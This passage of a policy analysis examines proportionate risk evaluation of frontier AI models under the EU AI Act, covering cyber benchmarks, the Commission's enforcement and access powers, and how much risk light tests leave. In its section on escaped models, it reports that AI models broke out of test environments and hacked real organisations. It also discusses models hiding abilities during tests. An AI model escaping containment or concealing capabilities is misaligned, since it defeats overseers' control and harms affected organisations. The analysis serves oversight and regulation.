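For a company that has trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold, $3,000 is very little, about 0.02% of the roughly €14 million that the training compute alone would cost by the earlier estimate. If model fees were the whole burden, even CyberGym could hardly be disproportionate. The argument for a cheaper test must therefore depend on staff time and intrusiveness, which the case study describes only in general terms.

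### Moving from the cheapest test to the costliest

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and demand more only if signs of higher risk appear. The model gets so much help in this test that success is only weak evidence of danger. A clear failure is more informative, since a model that cannot trigger a flaw when given the right file is unlikely to find one in a large codebase.

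If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, the regulator can require BountyBench, which shows where the model gets stuck. For example, the model might be able to exploit a flaw described in a report but not find one itself. CyberGym can then provide a more precise estimate. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The paper connects this approach with the Code's lighter-touch evaluations, whose results can also lead to more extensive testing.

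The saving depends on how many models stop early. In the invented example, three tests remain. If six of ten models stop after the test with planted flaws, three stop after the test with 50 real flaws and one goes on to the last test, testing all ten costs €650,000. Giving every model the most expensive test straight away would cost €4 million. If no model stops early, the step-by-step approach costs €4.55 million, which is €550,000 more than using only the most expensive test.

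### Whether models have outgrown the tests

Few leading models would stop early today. Even before the *Science* article appeared, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, had triggered 13 of the 14 flaws in HonestCyberEval, which left almost no room for better models to score higher. The flaws and their solutions are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. By the article's criterion of sensitivity, the test was probably already unsuitable for the best models, though it could still screen weak ones.

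CyberGym did not stay difficult for much longer. In June 2025, the best single model scored 17.9% without extended reasoning. In April 2026, less than two months after the *Science* article, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst, which adds that several firms have since claimed more than 90%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives 85.6% for OpenAI's specialised model and 83.8% for Mythos 5.

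The remaining gap is partly noise. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague and calls the benchmark essentially saturated. depthfirst found that some apparent failures came from the testing software or from mismatches between a flaw's description and its fix. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 because of saturation.

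The published BountyBench scores come from early-2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how hard the test is now. Even then, scores on the Patch tasks had little room to improve, while scores on the Detect tasks had the most, especially without hints.

Evaluators of leading models therefore need newer tests. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026), from a team that includes some of CyberGym's developers, uses 920 flaws from 139 projects. An agent must find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it, in that order. In the experiments, agents were good at repairing flaws but had trouble finding them and proving that they existed.

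ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The test's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow such an attack in the default setting. If OpenAI used that setting, its model has already reached about three-quarters of the maximum possible score.

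The company Irregular has gone further with FrontierCyber, which gives models real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences and no planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains how the company scores a test that may have no solution. Irregular's testers estimate each target's difficulty in advance and give credit for partial progress. For instance, they install an app with a unique name on a phone. If the model mentions that name while attacking the phone's browser, it has probably got past the browser's restrictions. The benchmark took six months to build, and human experts judge some of the results. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, declared an equity interest in Irregular.

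Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark in June for the ability in the case study, which is finding unknown flaws in source code. CyberGym-E2E, from the same month, may fill part of the gap. An internal Anthropic test comes close to measuring this ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials, about the same as two earlier models. It did better at exploitation, earning the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Because the test is internal to Anthropic, a regulator could not easily require other companies to run it.

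As models improve, cheap tests stop being sensitive enough, so the cheapest suitable test becomes more expensive. The same rule of proportionality can therefore require more work each year. A regulator should also avoid writing particular benchmarks into lasting rules. If the AI Office had required CyberGym in February 2026, companies would have been paying for a nearly uninformative test by the summer.

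### Screening by general capability

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) suggests another way to save effort. Vanschoren wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the views are Vanschoren's own. The study mainly concerns which models should count as having systemic risk. It would combine two triggers: high general capabilities and poor results on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour.

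To limit the cost, Vanschoren divides testing into two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take inexpensive tests of general ability and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model would then take targeted tests, such as those for cyber offence or biological weapons, if it exceeded a capability threshold, raised a red flag or was meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. A group of experts would set the threshold, and Vanschoren suggests updating the benchmarks every six months.

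Mougan and colleagues also begin with cheap tests, but theirs are simplified versions of the dangerous task. A test of general ability costs less, because companies run such tests anyway and one result can serve for several risks, but it is less specific. Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks mainly because a model with modest general scores can still be dangerous in a particular field. Yet the first tier has no test for cyberattacks or weapons, so such a model would usually not undergo the tests that could reveal the danger. Adding a cheap test with planted flaws to the first tier would solve much of this problem for cyber risk.

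The first tier also has a weak legal basis. The Act does not require providers of ordinary general-purpose models to look for systemic risks, so either they would have to volunteer or the Commission would have to run the tests. The approach in *Science* better fits the Code's requirement that providers of models in the systemic-risk class assess all four specified risks, whatever the model's general ability.

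### When a cheap failure is misleading

Both proposals save money by treating a failed test as evidence that the model lacks the ability, but results from the three cyber tests suggest that failures often do not reflect what a model can do. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the CyberGym tasks when Wang and colleagues gave it minimal reasoning, and 22% when they gave it more. OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Ristea and Mavroudis found that o1-preview refused some tasks that it later solved.

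BountyBench (Zhang et al.) provides the clearest example because it tested the same model, OpenAI's o3, with two agent programs. With OpenAI's own coding tool, o3 succeeded at 12.5% of the Detect tasks and 90% of the Patch tasks. With a simpler custom agent, it succeeded at 0% and 35%, and the fees were about four times as high. An evaluator with only the custom agent would have paid more and wrongly concluded that o3 could not find flaws at all.

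Pass-or-fail scores can also hide near misses. In one HonestCyberEval task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the vulnerability in Nginx and wrote a nearly correct attack, but aimed it at a page that did not exist. The test counted this as a failure. But the scenario involves a malicious person using the model, and a competent attacker might have corrected the address in seconds.

The test is also small, so a model that triggers none of the 14 planted flaws could still have a true success rate of up to about 19% on similar ones. Mougan and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring the model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously". Meeting that condition can take several days of skilled work on top of a few dollars in fees, but this is usually still far less than a full set of realistic tests requires.

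### No common scale for information

No single score exists for how much information a test provides, although the invented example assumed that experts could assign one. Mougan and colleagues accept that information has several dimensions and that one test may be better than another on some and worse on others. They ask researchers to find out how much information makes a test suitable, when two tests are equally effective, and how to reduce burden without losing information. They also want developers of new tests to publish comparisons with existing tests on burden and effectiveness.

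Epoch AI has combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which shows that very different tests can be put on a common scale. But the index ranks models by ability and does not measure how much a test reveals about the risk of harm.

A better measure might be how much a result would change an estimate of that risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores using Bayesian networks to help make decisions about cyber risk. These are diagrams of linked events whose probabilities change as evidence comes in. Evaluators could use such a network to work out in advance how much each possible test result would change the risk estimate. The probabilities would still depend partly on expert opinion, but other experts could at least see and challenge them.

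This measure would also show when a test is not worth running at any price. If a company has already decided to treat its model as highly capable of cyberattacks and apply its strongest safeguards, another test of the same ability may not change what the company does. It would do better to spend the money testing those safeguards.

Even with better measures, someone has to decide how much burden a given amount of information justifies. Mougan and colleagues call this a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Two regulators could therefore follow the method correctly and require different tests. The courts are unlikely to settle such differences, because they allow EU institutions some discretion in complex technical assessments. The method is still useful because it requires regulators to name the alternatives they considered and explain why a less burdensome one was not enough. A provider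 can then contest that reasoning, for instance by showing that a less burdensome test gives the same result.

### Proportionality and precaution

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is certain. Mougan and colleagues use this principle to answer the worry that proportionality will lead to too little testing. In their view, the need to keep testing until evaluators are adequately confident "carries considerable weight" in the balancing step. A regulator should therefore not accept an uncertain result just because the next test is more expensive.

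This argument is convincing for the early steps, where another test costs thousands of euros and the possible harm is enormous. It is less helpful for later steps because the paper does not define adequate confidence. Evaluators can never prove that a model will not find a dangerous flaw, so there is always another test to run. If precaution had no limit, proportionality would never rule out a test. The Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, which the paper cites, requires precautionary measures to be proportionate.

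One way to reconcile the two principles is to require, as a precaution, that a company not treat a dangerous ability as absent while it remains plausible. Proportionality can then guide whether the company tests further or assumes that the model has the ability and adds safeguards. For the best models, which already score near the maximum on many cyber tests, adding safeguards will often be more sensible. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5.1. It placed the model in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk, but because the test results were so strong, it added safeguards to the public version that block potentially harmful offensive uses.

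## How the Commission checks evaluations and runs its own

A company that skips or shortens part of an evaluation explains why in its Model Report, but until August 2026 the AI Office could do little more than object if the explanation was weak. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an AI Office official had said larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. Since 2 August, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand the information, run its own tests on the model, order changes and fine the provider.

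### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office still begins with talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. The Act has its own conditions for each step:

| Step | When the Commission can use it | What the provider must do or faces |
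|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Supply documents and answers by a deadline |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | Optional before a request or a corrective measure | Discuss its tests, safeguards and procedures |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk at Union level | Give access to the model |
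| Corrective measures (Article 93) | They are "necessary and appropriate" | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Pay up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can evaluate a model on two grounds, the first of which restricts it much more than the second. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model to check the provider's compliance only if the answers to an information request were insufficient. This condition reflects the necessity part of proportionality, since questions are less of a burden than a test. The second ground, investigating systemic risks, has no such condition. The Act mentions an alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason to start, but the Commission can act without one.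 Because this ground covers every model with systemic risk, the Commission can nearly always use it to evaluate such a model without requesting information first. It must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, but it need not follow the Board's advice.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU, but that power doesn't expressly extend to Article 55. The Commission therefore doesn't seem to have an express power to order a company to repeat a poor evaluation. It can fine the company for the breach, or evaluate the model itself and order mitigation if the results raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Withdrawing a model is a harsher measure, but Article 93 sets no such threshold for it, so the general principle of proportionality has to limit its use. Under that principle,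 the Commission should not withdraw a model if a better filter would deal with the risk.

A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. This may be the most likely outcome for a company that tested too little but is willing to test more.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €40 million. Because €15 million is more than a third of the smaller company's annual turnover, the duty to keep the actual fine proportionate matters most for small providers. The Commission can impose these fines for refusing access or giving misleading answers, as well as for failing to evaluate. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema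 of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

### What the Commission can ask to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers it regulates. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools and components the provider must make available, the conditions, and the time limit. It may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, which can decide whether a test is possible at all. For example, 1,500 tasks with ten attempts each, at 20 minutes an attempt, take 5,000 hours in total. That is about seven months if the provider allows one attempt at a time, or about two days if it allows a hundred in parallel.

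Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Within that limit, it can range from an ordinary programming interface (API) to the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access the provider gives its own employees, and the wording "may include but is not limited to" allows for more.

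If the Commission applied the necessity test of Mougan and colleagues to itself, it would ask for the least intrusive access that could answer its question:

| Question | Access that would probably be enough |
|---|---|
| Did the company report its benchmark scores correctly? | API access to the version it tested |
| Do the filters stop determined attackers? | API access, with permission to attack |
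| What can the model do without its refusals? | API access to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Does the model hide an ability during tests? | Its activations and chain of thought |
| Can cheap further training remove the refusals? | The weights, or a service for training the model on the provider's computers |
| Could the model escape from its test environment? | The hosting infrastructure |

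The regulation contains no such ladder. The Act requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request and the reasons for it, which gives the provider something to contest, but neither the Act nor the regulation expressly requires the Commission to explain why less access would not be enough. A provider can challenge an access decision in the EU courts, but it normally has to comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

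The most sensitive provision lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could track its access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Like the Code's limits on storing what outside evaluators type, this keeps the provider from training on the tests. But providers also use logs to detect when someone is copying their weights. If the Commission works through an API, the provider loses little security by not recording the test questions. If the Commission has direct access to the weights, switching off all logs would remove a way to detect theft where theft would do the most damage. The sensible reading of "necessary" is that the provider stops recording the content of the tests but keeps recording large data transfers.

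### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up from such a call, or through a procurement procedure, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 members, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same document announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser. His tasks include model testing. Most of the panel's members work in academia, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

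When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. The Commission only has to take these facts "into account", so it can still appoint someone who tested a rival's model within the past year. A strict bar on experts with such contracts would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, because AI companies are their main customers.

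The provider has little say. It can object to an appointed expert, but the regulation provides for ending the appointment in response only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert fails the criteria. The regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable information security, which the Commission must assess before appointing them.

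### Urgent measures and the right to reply

A provider's strongest procedural rights apply late in the process, once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings and is considering a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply. The draft regulation of March 2026 allowed 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply may not exceed 50 pages, but annexes that serve only as evidence don't count towards the limit, so a provider can attach its full test data.

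The provider also gets the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers and experts whom the provider names in advance may read the rest of the file without redactions. This protects confidential material supplied by other companies or evaluators, but the provider's own engineers, who are best placed to spot a mistake in a test, may never see the complete evidence.

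The Commission can act much faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can then order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures. Article 94 of the Act gives providers the hearing rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules. Under those rules, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before a measure is taken, but in urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards.

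A provider could also question whether this power is valid. The regulation cites Article 92(6), on how to conduct evaluations, and Article 101(6), on proceedings that may lead to fines, as its legal bases. Banning a model before any such proceedings exist arguably goes beyond setting the details of either. The Commission's discretion is widest here and its legal basis least certain, although it could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

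### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in August, when it sent providers requests for information. The Commission does not appear to have published the date, and the best available is Monday 24 August, given by Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers and had followed the office's earlier, more cooperative supervision at first hand. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but that cannot be right for all of the requests, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had already received them.

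One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the second set alone. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions. Borak's total of more than 30 fits Virkkunen's figures better than Mondaq's count does. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

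The office titled the document "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient because a company need not answer a simple request under the separate rules for AI systems that the office supervises. Mondaq explains that a provider of a general-purpose model, however, can be fined for ignoring one. Virkkunen added that, along with the questions, the office had sent companies guidance on how external evaluations should be done. The guidance probably affects the amount of testing more than the questions do, since a company that has read it can no longer easily claim that the Code was vague.

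### The escaped models

The second round resulted from accidents during model testing. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a set-up mistake had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

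Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. The scientific panel, which had held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office wanted to know about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. This is close to the order the Act suggests, with talks first and binding questions if the talks fall short.

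Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

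That answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, under which a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run. It would also make a company's duty to test depend on whether its containment had already failed, even though the duty is meant to prevent accidents. The Commission could more safely rely on the fact that both companies sell other models with systemic risk in the EU. How a company contains its models during tests is relevant to whether it manages the risks of those other models, so questions about containment fall under Article 91 whatever the status of the escaped models. An order for access to an unreleased research model would be much easier to challenge.

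In the regulation's terms, this is a stage before an investigation, although several outlets call it one, because the Commission has not announced proceedings that could lead to a fine. By early December 2026, it had also not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a corrective measure. The panel met again on 23 November and was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and on the Code's four specified risks.

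### A few dozen people

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, put the number working on AI safety at 40. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, with 38 on the safety team and 34 on the compliance team. The figures of 36, 40 and 38 probably describe roughly the same safety team at different times. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

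By a rough calculation, such a team could read every Model Report it receives but carry out only a fraction of the evaluations needed to test the models itself. Suppose ten providers each send in three reports a year, and two people spend six weeks on each report. Reading them all would take about eight full-time staff. If a thorough evaluation of one risk in one model takes five people three months, 38 people spending a quarter of their time on evaluations could complete about seven a year. Testing ten new models for four specified risks each would require 40. Outside experts can help, but someone in the office has to choose them, instruct them and understand their results.

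The AI Office must therefore rely on providers' own evidence most of the time, and this is riskiest when providers claim exemptions. A company that wrongly claims its model is no riskier than an earlier one avoids outside testing for that risk, and often only the office can notice the error.

The office can check most of these claims cheaply. If a company says it could not find an evaluator, the office can check its records of the search and ask a few evaluators whether the company contacted them. If a company relies on a comparison between two models, the office can rerun the benchmarks on both through an API, often for a few thousand euros. The rerun would also show whether the company had tried much harder to bring out the old model's abilities than the new one's.

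The office does not need to check every claim. If it examined one in five, chosen at random, a company that made five unfounded claims would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked. Random checks of documents need only an information request, but random retests are harder to justify legally, because the office could not call the information in a complete and plausible Model Report "insufficient". It would have to justify the retest as an investigation of systemic risk, which is convincing for a model near a dangerous level but rather weak for a small one.

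Outside tips can help the AI Office decide what to check. The Commission has opened an anonymous whistleblower channel for people who work with providers, and Article 89(2) lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider. Help Net Security notes that the complaints tool for the general public does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Employees are the most promising source because customers can tell when documentation is missing but will seldom know, for example, that a biology test used poor prompts.

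### How early and how hard to enforce

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible accident yet.

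There is also pressure in the other direction. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. CMS, a law firm that advises providers, pointed to the breadth of the access powers, the tight rules on defence and the strict format for replies. An information request mostly takes staff time, which a frontier company can easily spare. Confidentiality is the more serious concern. The weights of a leading model are worth billions and could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

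These positions conflict less than they seem to. Proportionality also supports Touzet's proposal to focus on a few companies, because the possible harm is greatest at those companies and the burden is smallest relative to their size. The August requests came early and cost providers little. The case for waiting is stronger for access to weights and for interim bans, where a mistake could be expensive and a court defeat could discourage the Commission from using the power again.

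The AI Office could reduce the risk of leaks by testing on the provider's premises or on hardware the provider supplies, which the Code already allows for evaluators who study a model after its release. The regulation allows for this because each access decision must set its own conditions.

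## What reduced evaluation does to a systemic risk assessment

Some reductions in evaluation leave a company knowing less about its own model, while others only reduce the number of people who can question its findings. The difference matters because the AI Office can recheck only a fraction of what companies report.

| What it cuts | Reduction | Trigger | Evidence removed | Remaining safeguard | Who can check |
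|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Lighter-touch evaluation | The model is between full assessments | Results that meet Appendix 3 | Worrying results lead to more testing | AI Office |
| Testing | Reuse of earlier results | The results are "still appropriate" | Fresh results for the current version | New full assessment if the case for the model weakens | AI Office, on request |
| Testing | Simpler method | It conclusively rules out the risk | State-of-the-art results | Recorded justification | AI Office, on request |
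| Testing | No six-monthly update | Unchanged model, imminent successor, or similarly safe for every risk | A repeated full assessment | Lighter tests and monitoring | AI Office |
| Testing | No duty for most modifiers | Up to a third of the original compute | Any test of the modified model | Original provider tests its safeguards against fine-tuning | AI Office, for the original model only |
| Outside scrutiny | No outside evaluation of a similarly safe model | Comparison with a safe reference model | Outsiders' results before and after release | The company's own tests | AI Office, by rerunning the benchmarks |
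| Outside scrutiny | No outside evaluation after a failed search | No qualified evaluator found | Outsiders' results before release | Allowance for uncertainty; free access after release | AI Office and the evaluators contacted |
| Reporting | Shorter Model Report | SME or SMC | Detail | Full records | AI Office, on request |
| Reporting | No public summary | Similarly safe model | What the public can read | Full report to the AI Office | AI Office only |

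The cuts to reporting are the easiest to reverse. A signatory must keep its detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, so the AI Office can request any detail missing from a report. If a test was never run, there are no results to request. Losing an outside evaluation removes evidence about the model as well as scrutiny.

In nearly every row, the AI Office is the main or only body that can check. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to models and documents will not be enough, because providers do not have to disclose their judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The paper slightly overstates the problem for signatories, since the Code requires them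 to justify accepting the risks and to keep track of key decisions. But no measure expressly requires a company to explain why it stopped testing when it did, which is the choice that matters most for a reduced evaluation.

Evaluations are also difficult to compare between companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological evaluations. It also finds that they have concentrated on the ordinary public versions of their models and paid less consistent attention to others, such as those in trusted-access programmes. The AI Office may therefore be unable to tell which company tested least, even with every company's Model Report.

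### From a test result to a release decision

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, the company uses evaluation results, the risk model and information about incidents to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.

The company then applies its acceptance criteria under Measure 4.1. For the four specified risks, these must include systemic risk tiers. The company defines the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include the model's tendencies or the risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company's Framework must describe the safeguards each tier calls for and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

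The company applies the safety margin when it compares the model with the tiers. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty for the margin to cover: the source of the risk may change, for instance because the model improves after the assessment; the assessment may be wrong; and the safeguards may fail. A weaker test makes the assessment less certain. Reusing old scores can also add uncertainty about the model itself, which may have improved since the test.

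Finally, the company decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, since Measure 4.2 lets it go ahead only if they are.

Tiered evaluation doesn't work well if nobody knows where a tier begins. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, thezvi agrees with the company that the model had not reached its second biological threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it had. Graders estimated that reproducing expert teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a number for the threshold, nobody can tell how far below it the model is or whether that margin is wide enough.

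The same review disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached a threshold for autonomy. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3, though that estimate was for a newer internal model. A margin should matter most when estimates vary this widely.

### How much risk a pass leaves behind

A lighter test leaves a company less certain that a model that passes is below a given risk tier. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have crossed a tier for cyber risk, so before testing, each model has a 10% chance of being one of them. A light test misses 30 of the 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, so 30 models above the tier and 810 below it pass. Of the 840 models that pass, about 3.6% have crossed the tier.

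A thorough test with the same rate of false alarms misses five of the 100. Of the 815 models that pass, about 0.6% have crossed the tier. The company sees a "pass" in both cases, but a model that passes the light test is almost six times as likely to have crossed the tier.

In general, if *p* is the chance before the test, *m* the share of dangerous models the test misses and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that a passing model has crossed the tier is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)). The starting chance matters as much as the test:

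| Chance before the test | Chance after passing the light test | Chance after passing the thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 5.3% |

A light test of a model with a 1% starting chance leaves less risk than a thorough test of one with a 10% starting chance. Proportionality relies on this arithmetic, which justifies lighter testing as long as the low estimate of the starting chance is well founded.

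A lighter test needs a larger safety margin. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance that a model has reached the tier unnoticed. If the chance before testing is 10%, a pass on the thorough test meets that limit, but a pass on the light test does not. To get below 1% with the light test, the company would have to lower the score at which it treats a model as having reached the tier until the test missed only 5% of dangerous models. If the scores of dangerous and safer models follow bell curves of equal width, the test would then raise a false alarm for about 44% of the safer models instead of 10%. The money saved on testing would go to safeguards or follow-up tests for models that didn't need them.

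The calculation can also roughly estimate how much a second test helps. Suppose an outside evaluator runs another test with the same error rates, and the company acts on an alarm from either. If the two tests make independent errors, a model that passes both has about a 1.2% chance of having crossed the tier. If both miss the same models, the chance stays at 3.6%. A company that failed to find an outside evaluator should therefore plan for 3.6%, and one that found an evaluator should ask whether the two teams used different methods.

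Using weak tests for several risks increases the chance of missing at least one. Consider a model that, before testing, has a 10% chance of having crossed a tier for each of the four specified risks, with the risks independent of each other. If it passes a light test for each, it still has about a 14% chance of having crossed at least one tier unnoticed, compared with about 2.4% if the tests are thorough. The Code's requirement to judge the overall risk is therefore a reason not to use the lightest defensible test for every risk.

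These are the chances that a model has crossed a tier, not that it will cause harm. A company might reasonably accept a 3.6% chance for a tier at which a model saves skilled hackers a little time, but not for one at which it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The miss rates are also invented. Companies seldom know how often their tests miss a dangerous ability, because measuring this requires a better test for comparison.

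### What light tests miss

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limited one set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it could compare models. AISI warned that this limit understates what the models can do, especially recent ones, which benefit most from larger budgets. It has used up to 100 million tokens in some experiments.

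AISI also tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. The model completed the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. An evaluator who made only one attempt at the second network would have had about a 70% chance of seeing the model fail. The newer version appeared only a month after the model's launch and did better than the original, so a company that reuses earlier scores risks relying on outdated results even if it hasn't released a new model.

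Light tests can also miss a danger because none of their questions cover it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well public benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They reviewed documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to identify the benchmarks these companies used. They chose five and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. They used a language model to sort the questions by the capability or tendency each one tested, and checked the method against human experts' labels for a sample of 597 questions.

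On average, 61.6% of the benchmark questions relevant to the Code concerned the tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact), 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and about 7% covered everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, all of which are central to loss of control.

For those abilities, a pass on the six benchmarks provides no evidence that a model is safe. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before a test, and 90% of both dangerous and safe models pass, then a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

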